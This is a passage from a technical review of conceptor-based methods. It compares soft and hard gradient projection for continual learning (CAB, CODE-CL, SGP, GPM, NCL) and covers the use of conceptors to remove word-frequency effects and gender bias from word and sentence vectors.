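The fraction f describes a single step, and the damage from many steps can add up. In the hardest case, two tasks require different outputs for the same input. Suppose the old task required the output 1 for (1, 0) and the new one requires 0. A hard projection keeps the first weight at 1, so the layer never learns the new task. With a soft projection, every step of size 1 multiplies that weight by 1 − f. At α = 4, f is 1/17, and the old output falls from 1 to 0.55 after 10 steps and to 0.002 after 100. At α = 100, the output is still 0.99 after 100 steps but falls to 0.37 after 10,000.

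More generally, if plain gradient descent would overwrite the old output in about T steps, soft projection delays this to about (1 + α²σ)T steps. The final result is the same, because F is invertible whenever α is finite. The update GF is then zero only if G is zero, so training can stop only where the new task's loss is flat.

The delay matters less when the new task has many solutions. In the table's example, training stops once the new error reaches zero, and continuing for longer does no further harm. For a single linear layer with squared error, the soft projection also makes a good choice among these solutions. Every step adds a multiple of xᵀF for some new input x, and it follows that training ends at the solution with the smallest value of

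‖ΔW‖² + α² Σ E‖ΔW x‖²,

where ΔW is the total weight change, the average E runs over one old task's inputs and the sum runs over all the old tasks. In other words, it picks the solution that changes the old outputs least, with some allowance for keeping the weight change small.

Deep networks have no such assurance. Classifiers usually train on a loss that approaches zero but never reaches it, so the gradient never fully vanishes and the weights keep changing. Stopping early limits how far they move, and *CODE-CL* does stop early, after at most 200 passes through each task's data. Its training objective has no term that pulls the weights back towards their old values.

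Kao and colleagues identify the same weakness in OWM and in a related method for recurrent networks by Duncker and colleagues. In their example of a network with two weights, projected gradient descent first moves along a direction that hardly affects the old task, then drifts to the best point for the new task and loses performance on the old one. They note that this can happen unless the learning rate is exactly zero in the directions that interfere.

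### The quadratic penalty inside CAB

CAB does have a term that pulls the weights back. Training stops when the complete update vanishes, which means

GF + 2λΔW = 0,

where G is now the gradient of the new loss and ΔW = W − W_old. Multiplying on the right by F⁻¹ = I + α² Σ R_j, with R_j for the correlation matrix of old task j, gives

G + 2λΔW(I + α² Σ R_j) = 0.

The left side is the gradient of

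L_new + λ(‖ΔW‖² + α² Σ E‖ΔW x‖²).

So CAB stops at a stationary point of the new loss plus a penalty on changes to the weights and to the old outputs. In a deep network, each layer contributes its own penalty, with x as the layer's old inputs and ΔW x as the change before the non-linear function. (This is a derivation from CAB's update rule, not a result taken from the CAB papers.)

Suppose a linear layer has the loss ½‖Wx − y‖² and W_old minimised the total loss on the old tasks. A weight change ΔW then raises that loss by exactly ½ Σ E‖ΔW x‖². Setting λα² = ½ makes CAB's penalty equal to this increase plus the small term λ‖ΔW‖². Without that term, CAB would reach the same weights as joint training on all the tasks. Joint training adds the losses, which is a good reason for OR to add the correlation matrices instead of averaging them.

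In the disjoint MNIST experiment, He and Jaeger set λ to 0.005 and α to 9, so λα² was about 0.4. This is the right order of magnitude, though the equality is not exact for a network with sigmoid units. In the case of two conflicting targets, the old output would fall to 0 without the penalty. With these values, it would settle at 0.45, close to the compromise of 0.5 that joint training would reach.

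Aperture and penalty strength therefore need tuning together. If training is short, the aperture α largely determines how much of the old task the model retains. If training is long, the result depends on λ(1 + α²σ), where λ is the penalty strength, so when λ is zero, no finite aperture protects a direction in which the tasks conflict.

Kao and colleagues derived an update of the same kind from Bayesian statistics, apparently independently, since they do not discuss CAB. Their method, natural continual learning (NCL), approximates what the old tasks have established about the weights θ by a Gaussian distribution. Its centre μ is the old solution, and its precision matrix Λ is large in directions where a change would harm old tasks. The update is

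θ ← θ + γ[Λ⁻¹∇ℓ − λ(θ − μ)],

where γ is the learning rate and ℓ is the log-probability of the new data, which training increases. Using I + α² Σ R_j as the precision for each row of a layer's weights turns Λ⁻¹ into F and gives CAB's update, apart from a factor of 2 in λ.

NCL also multiplies each gradient on the other side by a second matrix, which reflects how much the network's answers depend on each of the layer's outputs. CAB and OWM have no such matrix, so they protect a strongly used input direction even if it has no effect on the network's answers.

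The experiments suggest that the pull towards old weights is useful but not always necessary. Kao and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 256 units on six stimulus-response tasks in sequence, with a million examples per task. OWM and Duncker's method avoided catastrophic forgetting without the pull, although NCL had the lowest average loss. NCL also did better than both on 15 harder tasks in a network of 30 recurrent units, which had less space. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, NCL did better than OWM in the task-incremental and domain-incremental tests but slightly worse in the class-incremental tests. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the pull, because NCL's second matrix also differs from those of the other methods.

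### How this relates to elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation also adds a quadratic penalty around the old weights, so it aims for the same kind of compromise as CAB. Unlike CAB, it gives each weight its own importance, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to the weights. Using only the diagonal amounts to assuming that the weights affect the predictions independently, which Qu and colleagues point out is almost never true.

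For example, suppose all the old inputs lie along (1, 1), with a total energy of 1. A weight change of (1, −1) leaves the old outputs unchanged, while a change of (1, 1) shifts them by 2 in mean square. In a linear layer, a diagonal penalty penalizes both changes by 1. A conceptor uses the whole matrix R, which gives the correct penalties of 0 and 2. But R does not measure how much each of the layer's outputs matters, which elastic weight consolidation accounts for.

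The methods also take different paths during training. Elastic weight consolidation follows the ordinary gradient of the penalised loss, which can lead through points where the old task is forgotten. In Kao and colleagues' two-weight illustration, the forgetting was temporary when the losses were bowl-shaped. When the new task's loss had several minima, training could settle permanently in one where the old task was forgotten. Multiplying the gradient by Λ⁻¹ keeps the weights near values that suit the old task throughout training.

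They tested this on the stimulus-response tasks by comparing NCL with a penalty method that had the same objective and approximation of Λ. The penalty method used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent size. With the penalty strength derived from Bayesian theory, it failed catastrophically. With a penalty 100 to 1,000 times as strong, it did about as well as the projection methods.

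Kao and colleagues suspected that a strong penalty helps partly because it makes Adam's rescaling resemble multiplication by Λ⁻¹. To test this, they raised the penalty strength only when calculating the rescaling, leaving the objective unchanged, and this also rescued performance. So at least part of the benefit of projection comes from changing the path that training takes through the weights.

### When the old activations move

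Both the projection and the penalty rely on correlation matrices that CAB computes at the end of each task. These matrices stay correct in the first layer, because the input data do not change, but go out of date in higher layers as the layers below learn.

Suppose h is the old input to the second layer and Δh is the amount by which changes in the first layer have moved it. The second layer's new output is

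(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh.

The second layer's matrix F limits only the term ΔWh. The term WΔh passes on the damage from the first layer at full strength. The last term, ΔWΔh, can be large too, because Δh may point in a direction that the old activations did not use, and F allows large weight changes there. CAB's penalty covers neither of these terms. CAB also cannot update the correlation matrices, because it keeps no old examples.

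With an exact null-space projection, Δh is zero at every layer, so the problem does not occur. It does occur whenever the projection treats weakly used directions as free, so GPM and Adam-NSCL have the same problem as the soft methods.

How much this matters depends on the size of Δh, and Kao and colleagues give some evidence that Δh can stay small. They tracked how a recurrent network responded to the same digits while NCL trained it on further tasks. Its responses to a digit changed while it learned the task with that digit, then remained highly stable. Duncker's method gave similar results, but responses kept changing in a network that rehearsed old examples. The networks were small and recurrent, and the stability might not carry over to a deep network that learns new features in every layer.

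### Repeated tasks harden the projection

C OR C is a conceptor with a larger aperture than C, so every repetition of a task makes the projection harder. After k tasks that each have energy σ in a direction, the fraction of the gradient that remains is

1/(1 + kα²σ),

which is the same as multiplying the aperture by √k. At α = 4, a direction with energy 0.01 keeps 86 per cent of its gradient after one task, 38 per cent after ten and 6 per cent after a hundred. This happens even if all hundred tasks are copies of the first and the network has nothing new to protect.

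Each copy counts as a separate task in CAB's penalty, so a different new task must compete with all hundred copies. The original aperture becomes less informative as the sequence grows. He and Jaeger set α to 4 for their ten permuted MNIST tasks, but by the end, a direction that every task used equally had an effective aperture of about 12.6.

OWM's projection hardens in the same way with every batch, so a task with twice as much data gets twice the weight. For networks that run out of capacity, Zeng and colleagues suggest a forgetting factor that gradually reduces the influence of old inputs. The averaging version of OR in *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* prevents hardening but weakens the protection of directions that only one task uses.

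A hard projection does not have this problem with exact copies. Once the stored directions hold the required share of a task's energy, repeating the same activations adds no more directions. It can still fill up when the tasks differ, and protecting too many directions makes later tasks harder to learn. Kao and colleagues saw something similar when they used the matrices from Duncker's method in NCL. Performance on the first task was better than with NCL's own matrices, but it got progressively worse on later tasks, which fits their view that Duncker's method overestimates how many directions matter.

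### Choosing between them

A hard projection is the better choice when the old inputs leave many directions completely unused, which is most likely in wide layers, early in a sequence of tasks. It then protects the old outputs for any length of training, without a pull towards the old weights, and the new task can use the free directions at full speed. It also suits cases where old outputs must not change at all, as long as the projection covers every input that matters. However, it prevents any learning on a new task whose inputs lie entirely in used directions.

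Soft projection is more useful when energies fall off gradually, with no obvious cut-off, or when the layer is nearly full. It allows a large gain on the new task in exchange for a small loss on old ones, and a slight change in its setting never switches a direction from blocked to free. But it needs a stopping rule or a pull towards the old weights. The pull is safer because it does not require guessing the right number of steps.

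The practical difference is often smaller than the names suggest, because methods of each kind use elements of the other. The method in *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) trains one set of weights with Adam-NSCL's hard projection, then averages it with a second set for the new task. After t tasks, the second set makes up 1/t of the average, so changes that the projection would have blocked can enter at reduced strength. Pham and colleagues likewise combine a hard projection with their penalty on large weights.

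The most direct recent evidence is the *CODE-CL* test from the second section, which raised α from 4 to 16 and so made the protection of strongly used directions about 16 times stronger. Forgetting was already low, and the harder projection removed most of it with almost no loss of accuracy. The test does not show what would happen in a network that was short of space, where the choice between soft and hard projection should matter more.

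Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. *CODE-CL* reports higher accuracy than GPM, but its method also learns to reuse directions that old and new tasks share, so we can't credit the whole gain to soft projection. SGP is a closer test of softness alone because it keeps GPM's stored directions and varies how strongly it blocks each one. *CODE-CL* reports that SGP improved both accuracy and forward transfer over GPM.

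## Can a new task reuse directions that earlier tasks occupy?

A projection that protects old tasks also fixes how a layer responds to anything the new task has in common with them. The new task can still use those responses. A network that has learned to detect wheels in photographs of trucks will also detect them in photographs of buses, and the output units for buses can use this. But training can't adjust the wheel detector to suit buses better. The restriction is tightest when the inputs of the two tasks overlap most, which is also when earlier learning should be most useful. Saha and Roy, who introduced SGP in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), blame strictly orthogonal updates for poor results on new tasks.

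A soft projection lets part of the gradient through, but this may worsen performance on old tasks. For example, the two-input layer with weights (1, 0) must output 1 for the old input (1, 0). If the new task requires 2.5 for the input (2, 0), the first weight must be 1.25, which changes the old output to 1.25 too. No aperture satisfies both tasks, because both outputs depend only on the first weight.

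*CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, ICCV 2025) gives each new task a few weights of its own for the directions it shares with earlier tasks.

### A small private matrix for each task

In a layer with shared weights W, the new task uses the effective weights

W_eff = W(I + UMUᵀ).

The columns of U are K perpendicular unit vectors along the shared directions, and M is a K × K matrix learned only for this task. For an input x, Uᵀx gives the components along the K directions, M mixes them, and U converts the result back into a vector, which is added to x. The shared weights then act on this altered input. In the example, U is the single direction (1, 0) and M is a single number m. With m = 0.25, the new input (2, 0) becomes (2.5, 0), and the unchanged weights give the required 2.5.

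M can only rearrange the K responses that W already produces. It can make an input along one shared direction trigger the response to another, or suppress a response altogether. M therefore has K² entries, regardless of how many outputs the layer has.

The first task trains without restrictions. For each later task, the procedure at every layer is as follows, with A for the used-space conceptor:

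1. Run 125 examples of the new task through the network before training on it. Record the layer's inputs and compute their conceptor, C_pre.
2. Compute C_pre AND A, which describes the overlap, and divide its quota by the quota of A.
3. If this ratio exceeds a threshold ε, use the K strongest directions of C_pre AND A as the columns of U and add a trainable M. Otherwise, use W alone.
4. Train the network. Multiply the gradient of W by F = I − A, and train M with its ordinary gradient.
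5. Run 125 examples through the trained network, compute their conceptor C_post, and replace A with A OR C_post.

The main experiments used ε = 0.5 and K = 80.

The ratio in step 3 is a questionable measure of overlap. AND never gives a larger quota than either of its inputs, so the ratio can't exceed the quota of C_pre divided by the quota of A. Once the used space is more than twice the size of a single task's space, no new task can pass a threshold of 0.5, even one that lies entirely within the used space. In a long and varied sequence of tasks, layers could therefore stop receiving an M just as they run out of free directions. Dividing by the quota of C_pre instead would measure what share of the new task's space is already in use.

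### Why M leaves earlier tasks alone

Training M for a new task can't change any earlier task's output, because earlier tasks don't use it. The first task runs with W alone, and every later task runs with its own U and M, which stay fixed once its training ends. Only changes to W can do harm. If ΔW is such a change, the response of an earlier task with matrices U and M shifts by

ΔW x + ΔW U(MUᵀx).

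The soft projection limits the first term as usual. It also limits the second, because the columns of U lie in directions that A already protected when the task began. Large entries in M weaken the protection by magnifying any change the projection lets through.

M can reduce forgetting, because it removes errors that would otherwise keep changing W. Suppose that in the example m starts at zero, the aperture is 4, and both m and W train in very small steps. Training ends with m at about 0.23 and the first weight at about 1.015. The old output is then also about 1.015, compared with 1.25 for the soft projection without M.

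Step 5 may have a flaw. As Apolinario and colleagues describe it, this step runs the examples through the shared weights W without M. But the finished task uses M, so above the first layer the recorded activations would not be the ones that need protecting. The error may be only in the description, since forgetting was low in their experiments.

Using M requires a task label for every test input. For example, applying the new task's m = 0.25 to the old input gives 1.25 instead of 1. With task labels, one could also keep a separate network for each task, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, and the method comes closer to doing this as K grows. If K equals the number of inputs and W is square and invertible, W(I + UMUᵀ) can be any matrix, so each task effectively has its own weights.

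One early experiment came fairly close to this. The first version of *CODE-CL*, a preprint from November 2024, includes a test on ten tasks of permuted MNIST, with 100 units in each hidden layer and K = 80, so M could cover up to 80 of the 100 directions entering the layer above. The network reached 96.56 per cent, almost the same as the 96.70 per cent for joint training. CAB had reached 95.2 per cent with a single hidden layer of 100 units, but the two results are not directly comparable. The preprint describes its test as domain-incremental, yet choosing the right M requires the task label, which is not available in that setting. The conference version leaves this experiment out.

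### Results on three image benchmarks

The main experiments used three sequences of image tasks. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes into ten tasks, and Split miniImageNet divides 100 ImageNet classes into twenty. 5-Datasets consists of five whole collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), notMNIST (letters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). A five-layer network similar to AlexNet learned Split CIFAR-100, and a reduced version of ResNet-18 learned the other two sequences. Each task had its own output units, so these were task-incremental tests.

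Among the rival methods, trust region gradient projection (TRGP) also tries to reuse old directions. It finds the earlier tasks whose stored directions contain most of the new task's gradient, then allows learning along all of their directions. *CODE-CL* selects individual directions instead. The table gives the average final accuracy in per cent, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | 5-Datasets |
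|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 79.58 | 69.46 | 91.54 |
| GPM | 72.06 (−0.2) | 66.26 (−0.9) | 90.70 (−1.0) |
| TRGP | 75.24 (−0.1) | 65.08 (−0.5) | 92.81 (−0.1) |
| SGP | 75.69 (−1.4) | 68.50 (−2.0) | 90.42 (−1.6) |
| *CODE-CL* | 77.21 (−1.1) | 71.16 (−1.1) | 93.51 (−0.1) |

All these scores are averages over five runs. Apolinario and colleagues ran the four projection methods themselves and took the joint-training scores from the GPM paper. Their method had the highest accuracy of any continual-learning method on all three benchmarks, beating the best rival on each by an average of 1.15 points. The lead is clearest on Split CIFAR-100, where scores varied by less than 0.4 points between runs. On Split miniImageNet, SGP trailed by 2.7 points, but its scores varied by about 2.1 points. The strongest rival there was a version of GPM that also looks for flat regions of the loss, with a published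 score of 69.92.

The new method outperformed the others by learning new tasks better, not by forgetting less. On Split CIFAR-100, it learned each new task much better than GPM but forgot slightly more. Apolinario and colleagues measure how well a method learns new tasks by its relative forward transfer, which is its accuracy on each task right after learning it minus GPM's accuracy at the same point, averaged over all tasks. The new method scored 5.92, 4.17 and 1.82 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 4.74, 3.37 and 0.33 for SGP and 2.86, −1.56 and 1.16 for TRGP.

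These scores don't show that earlier tasks helped with later ones. GPM is a restrictive baseline, so a method can beat it just by restricting learning less. Demonstrating transfer would require comparing each task with the same network trained on that task alone, which the paper doesn't do. Apolinario and colleagues also credit transfer for their method's lead over joint training on two benchmarks. On miniImageNet, a difference in set-up could explain the lead equally well. GPM scored 66.26 per cent in their own runs but 60.41 in the paper that supplied the joint-training score, so joint training might have improved by a similar amount in their set-up.

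A further experiment divided the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 into seven tasks of ten classes, some of which shared five classes with the task before. The new method reached 76.89 per cent accuracy, against 75.00 for SGP, 74.77 for TRGP and 71.62 for GPM. If reusing shared directions were the main source of the advantage, the lead should grow when tasks share classes. The lead over SGP grew only slightly, from 1.5 points in the earlier test to 1.9, and the two tests also differ in other ways.

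On Split CIFAR-100, the method used about half as much GPU memory as TRGP and ran slightly faster, though GPM and SGP used even less memory and ran even faster. But the private matrices accumulate across tasks. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and K = 80, U and M together have about 170,000 entries per task, while the conceptor has 4.2 million in total. After about 25 tasks with an M in that layer, the private matrices take up as much space as the conceptor. *LANCE* (2025), a later method from the same laboratory, computes a fixed low-rank subspace for the activations once and reuses it. It reportedly matches the accuracy of gradient projection methods with a fraction of the memory.

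### How much of the gain comes from M?

Setting K to zero removes M and leaves only the soft projection. The table below shows the effect on 5-Datasets with an aperture of 4. Its last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| K | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Accuracy right after learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.67 | −1.36 | 92.76 |
| 20 | 92.70 | −0.43 | 93.04 |
| 40 | 93.08 | −0.33 | 93.34 |
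| 80 | 93.32 | −0.25 | 93.52 |

Without M, the method was about one point better than GPM. M added another 1.65 points, more than 60 per cent of the total gain over GPM. Most of those 1.65 points came from the first 20 directions.

Slightly more than half of M's contribution came from reduced forgetting, and the rest from better learning of new tasks. This is consistent with the two-input example, although the term "forward transfer" usually refers to better learning of new tasks. The five collections have little in common, so there is probably little useful knowledge to transfer between them. On Split CIFAR-100 and Split miniImageNet, where the tasks are more alike, raising K above 20 improved accuracy but hardly changed forgetting.

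Changing the threshold gives similar evidence for those two benchmarks. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.8 gives fewer layers an M. This lowered accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 from 77.21 to 75.71 per cent, almost exactly SGP's score, and on Split miniImageNet, with an aperture of 8, from 68.83 to 66.57 per cent, close to GPM's. So when too few layers used M, the method had little or no advantage over earlier projections on either benchmark.

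OWM's results also show that a soft projection alone does not prevent forgetting. Its matrix has the same form as F, but the GPM paper reports an accuracy of only 50.94 per cent for OWM on Split CIFAR-100, with a backward transfer of −30 points. The settings and training procedure must matter a great deal.

The ablations show that M helps, but they don't test whether it needs to act on shared directions. M also gives every task thousands of extra weights, which could help whichever directions they act on. A fair control would give each task an M of the same size in randomly chosen directions, or use the same number of weights in an ordinary adapter. Without such a control, we can't conclude that M helps by reusing earlier learning.

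The effect of the aperture α is harder to isolate because it influences both parts of the method. A larger α strengthens the protection of W and also raises the singular values of C_pre and A, which changes the overlap test and the directions assigned to M. Forgetting fell as α grew on all three benchmarks. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at α = 6, presumably because stronger protection reduced accuracy on new tasks more than it preserved accuracy on old ones. On Split miniImageNet, the best value was 16.

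### Why there are two scores for miniImageNet

The supplement to *CODE-CL* gives an accuracy of 68.83 per cent on Split miniImageNet for what should be the main settings, while the main table gives 71.16 per cent, a score obtained with a different aperture. The 2024 preprint used an aperture of 8 for Split miniImageNet and 4 for 5-Datasets, and its main results were 68.83 and 93.32 per cent. The 2025 version doubled both apertures and reached 71.16 and 93.51 per cent, but its supplement still contains the preprint's threshold tests and list of settings.

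The choice of aperture affects how the new method compares with others. At α = 8, it would match SGP's 68.50 per cent and fall behind the 69.92 per cent of the flatness-seeking version of GPM. On each benchmark, the final aperture is the one with the highest accuracy in the paper's own tests. As with CAB, a system that receives its tasks one at a time can't choose its aperture this way. But the threshold was not chosen for the best score, since ε = 0.2 gave a higher accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, 77.51 per cent.

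The backward transfer of −1.1 points on Split miniImageNet is probably another value left over from the preprint, which reports the same number, with the same variation between runs, for α = 8. With 20 tasks, final accuracy equals the average accuracy on each task right after learning it, plus 19/20 of the backward transfer. Using this relation with GPM's scores and the relative forward transfer of 4.17 points, the new method's backward transfer at α = 16 comes out at about −0.1. If that is right, the method forgets much less on this benchmark than the main table suggests.

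The competing methods' scores also changed between versions. The preprint used published results, including 62.83 per cent for SGP on Split miniImageNet. When Apolinario and colleagues ran SGP themselves, it scored 68.50, which reduced their lead over it from 6.0 points to 2.7 even though their own method had improved. On 5-Datasets, TRGP's published score was 93.56 per cent, just above the new method's 93.51, but it fell to 92.81 in their runs. Running every method in the same set-up is fairer than copying scores, and Roy helped develop GPM and SGP, so he knew both well. Still, a method's score can change as much between set-ups as scores differ between methods.

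### Independent comparisons and pretrained transformers

There appears to be no independent replication of these results, but *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) compares GPM and SGP in a different set-up. SGP reached 81.28 per cent and GPM 76.79 per cent on ten-task CIFAR-100, and 77.88 and 69.95 per cent on the twenty-task version. This supports the idea that scaling the protection of old directions works better than blocking them completely. But backward transfer on the twenty-task version was −10.5 points for SGP and −18.1 for GPM, far worse than in the experiments above, so their low forgetting may not carry over to other set-ups. In the same comparison, SGP combined with another technique scored 71.22 per cent on Split miniImageNet, level with the 71.16 per cent for *CODE-CL*.

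The direct evidence for pretrained transformers is one small experiment in the supplement. Apolinario and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a product BA of two thin trainable matrices. (This A is not the used-space conceptor.) They multiplied the gradient of A by I − C, where C is the conceptor of the earlier tasks' inputs. On a class-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100, their method reached 88.23 per cent accuracy, against 87.06 for InfLoRA, an existing method that also tries to keep LoRA updates from interfering.

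This result is promising in a harder test setting, but it is not evidence about reuse. The description of the experiment does not mention M, which would have required a task label. The description also leaves a gap in the argument that earlier tasks are protected. An input x from an earlier task produces the extra output BAx, so changing B by ΔB shifts that output by ΔB Ax even if A stays the same. Projecting the gradient of A does not limit this shift, and Apolinario and colleagues do not explain how they handle B.

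Other researchers are working on graded protection for pretrained models without conceptors. *Dynamic Multi Layer Null Space Projection for Vision Language Continual Learning* (2025) uses an adjustable coefficient to control how strongly it projects gradients in a vision-language model. For language models, *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) addresses the "orthogonality dilemma" named in its title. Its experiments cover T5, Llama 2 and Qwen models and ten earlier continual-learning methods, none of which uses conceptors. No published study appears to have tested conceptor-based continual learning on a language model.

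Such a test would have to account for the optimiser, because the main experiments on image networks used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar method. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. If F shrinks the gradient of one weight by a factor of 17 at every step, this rescaling restores almost the full step, and the soft projection has hardly any effect. A hard projection that sets the gradient to zero would still work, because rescaling leaves it at zero. When the protected directions combine several weights, Adam's rescaling can also turn a permitted step towards a blocked direction, which affects both kinds of projection. Applying F to Adam's finished step would avoid both problems.

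*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) tests SGP, a close relative of conceptor projection, on a 256-million-parameter language model that learned eight text domains in sequence. SGP lowered the forgetting score by about 14 per cent, from 12.6 to 10.8. Elastic weight consolidation lowered it to 11.5, and A-GEM, which stores examples from earlier tasks, to 10.6.

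## What can conceptors remove from word and sentence representations?

In continual learning, the matrix I − C multiplies gradients to reduce changes along the directions old tasks use. It can also multiply representations. If C describes unwanted variation, such as the effect of a word's frequency or of gender stereotypes, replacing every vector x by (I − C)x shrinks that variation. This keeps a fraction 1/(1 + α²σ) of the component along a direction with energy σ, as CAB does with gradients. The edit happens once and requires no retraining, so the small remaining components do not accumulate over thousands of steps.

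### Word frequency in word vectors

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Word2Vec, GloVe and Fasttext are well-known collections. Researchers usually measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that the strongest directions in such collections largely reflect how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. Their method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean vector and then deletes the two or three strongest directions completely.

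In *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018) replaced this deletion with a soft one. They computed R from the vectors of words that appear at least 200 times in a copy of Wikipedia, set α to 2 and multiplied every word vector by I − C. The table gives some of their correlations (times 100) between the cosines and human similarity ratings. For the sentence tests, they averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence.

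| Test | Vectors | Original | All-but-the-top | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (words) | Word2Vec | 44.20 | 45.10 | 46.82 |
| SimLex-999 (words) | GloVe | 40.83 | 44.97 | 48.53 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | GloVe | 28.33 | 32.23 | 36.36 |
| STS 2015 (sentences) | GloVe | 47.23 | 57.29 | 63.74 |
| STS 2012 (sentences) | Word2Vec | 57.22 | 57.67 | 54.31 |

The conceptor scored highest in 12 of 14 comparisons on words and 8 of 10 on sentences. The poor result in the last row comes from one of that test's five sentence sets, where the score fell from 53.15 to 35.14.

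These results don't isolate the effect of softness. All-but-the-top deletes two or three directions, while the conceptor damps all of them to some degree, so deleting more directions might have closed part of the gap. The scores for all-but-the-top also come from Mu and Viswanath's own paper.

The conceptor also changes how directions rank by energy, which a hard deletion cannot do. The edit reduces a direction's energy from σ to σ/(1 + α²σ)², which is largest at σ = α⁻². With an aperture of α = 2, energies of 4, 0.25 and 0.01 become about 0.014, 0.063 and 0.009, so the middle direction is now the strongest. A very large aperture shrinks all the vectors towards zero rather than cleanly deleting the strong directions. Because cosines do not depend on length, the directions that were weakest then dominate the comparison.

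Vectors that agree better with human ratings do not necessarily improve a program that uses them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a neural network that keeps track of what a user wants from a restaurant-finding system, trained on only 600 dialogues. With GloVe vectors, the conceptor raised accuracy from 90.3 to 92.4 per cent, while all-but-the-top raised it to 90.8. With Word2Vec, the conceptor raised accuracy from 74.0 to 85.6 per cent and all-but-the-top raised it to 85.1. The two methods gave equivalent results on other tasks, such as text classification. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can in principle learn either transformation in its own weights, so the starting vectors matter mainly when training data are scarce. Neither method visibly improved the Fasttext vectors, possibly because they are also built from parts of words and so depend less on word frequency.

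### Sentence vectors from a growing collection of texts

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a sentence, because words like "the" and "of" pull every average in the same direction. The smoothed inverse frequency (SIF) encoder of Arora, Liang and Ma corrects this by first weighting each word w by a/(p(w) + a), where p(w) is the word's frequency and a = 0.001. A word that makes up 5 per cent of the text therefore gets a weight of about 0.02. The encoder then finds the strongest direction u among the sentence averages q in a text collection, and removes u by replacing each q with q − uuᵀq.

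The direction u depends on the collection. An encoder fitted to news articles may suit tweets badly, and one fitted to both together may suit neither, especially if one collection is much larger. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Continual Learning for Sentence Representations Using Conceptors*, instead build up the common directions one collection at a time:

1. Compute a conceptor C from the word vectors of a list of stop words, which are very common words with little content.
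2. For each new collection, compute a conceptor from its sentence averages q, and combine it with C using OR.
3. To represent a sentence, replace its average q with q − Cq.

Only C needs to be stored, not the texts. The idea of including stop words came from an earlier conceptor paper, *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* (2018), which found that including them improved results.

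The experiment used GloVe vectors, an aperture of 1 and five collections of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, presented from the largest (news) to the smallest (tweets). After each collection arrived, Liu and colleagues tested the conceptor encoder on all five. They compared it with a SIF encoder refitted from scratch to all the collections so far, and with a zero-shot version that skips step 2 and so uses only the stop words. The scores are correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. For the first and third encoders, they are averages over the five stages.

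| Encoder | News | Captions | WordNet | Forums | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIF, refitted from scratch | 66.5 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 55.5 | 74.2 |
| Conceptor, stop words only | 65.6 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 61.5 | 75.2 |
| Conceptor, updated with OR | 69.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 76.2 |

The updated encoder scored highest on every collection. As other collections arrived, its score on news fell only slightly, while the SIF encoder's fell noticeably. The stop words alone account for 6.0 of the 7.0 points gained on forums, but nearly all of the gain on news and captions comes from the updates. An encoder that uses only the stop words never learns from the collections, so its score cannot fall as new ones arrive. The comparison with the SIF encoder also changes several things at once, because that encoder deletes one direction completely and uses no stop-word conceptor.

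OR gives each collection equal weight regardless of size, so large ones don't swamp small ones. However, as with repeated tasks in CAB, the removal gets stronger with every update. After the stop words and five collections, a direction that is equally strong in all six has an effective aperture about 2.4 times the original. Six conceptors did no visible harm, but a system that processed hundreds of collections would eventually suppress even weak directions that they share. The weighted average described earlier would avoid this.

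### Gender and race in word vectors

Word vectors also pick up stereotypes from the texts they are trained on. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures these stereotypes. For each career or family word, it takes the mean cosine with male names minus the mean cosine with female names. The effect size d is the mean of this difference for the career words minus its mean for the family words, divided by the standard deviation over both sets. A d of 0 means the two sets do not differ, and the maximum is 2.

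Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, computed conceptors from lists of gendered words and multiplied all the word vectors by I − C. They used three lists: pronouns and family words, a longer list with words such as "prince" and "hostess", and first names. Pooling the lists gives longer ones more weight. In the version that Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) used later, the lists have 22, 388 and 7,578 words, so the first makes up only 0.3 per cent of the pool. Computing a conceptor for each list and combining the three with OR gives the lists equal weight. The table shows the effect sizes for careers and families. The hard method, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, deletes the main gender direction.

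| Vectors | Original | Hard removal, pooled lists | Conceptor, pooled lists | Conceptors combined with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| Word2Vec | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Fasttext | 1.67 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

OR removed more bias than pooling in all three collections, and in GloVe it overshot and reversed the association. Equal weighting may not be the only reason, because OR also adds the energies from the three lists and so removes more than a pooled conceptor with the same aperture. Yifei and colleagues later found that tuning the aperture did not help with BERT, which is some evidence against the explanation based on added energies.

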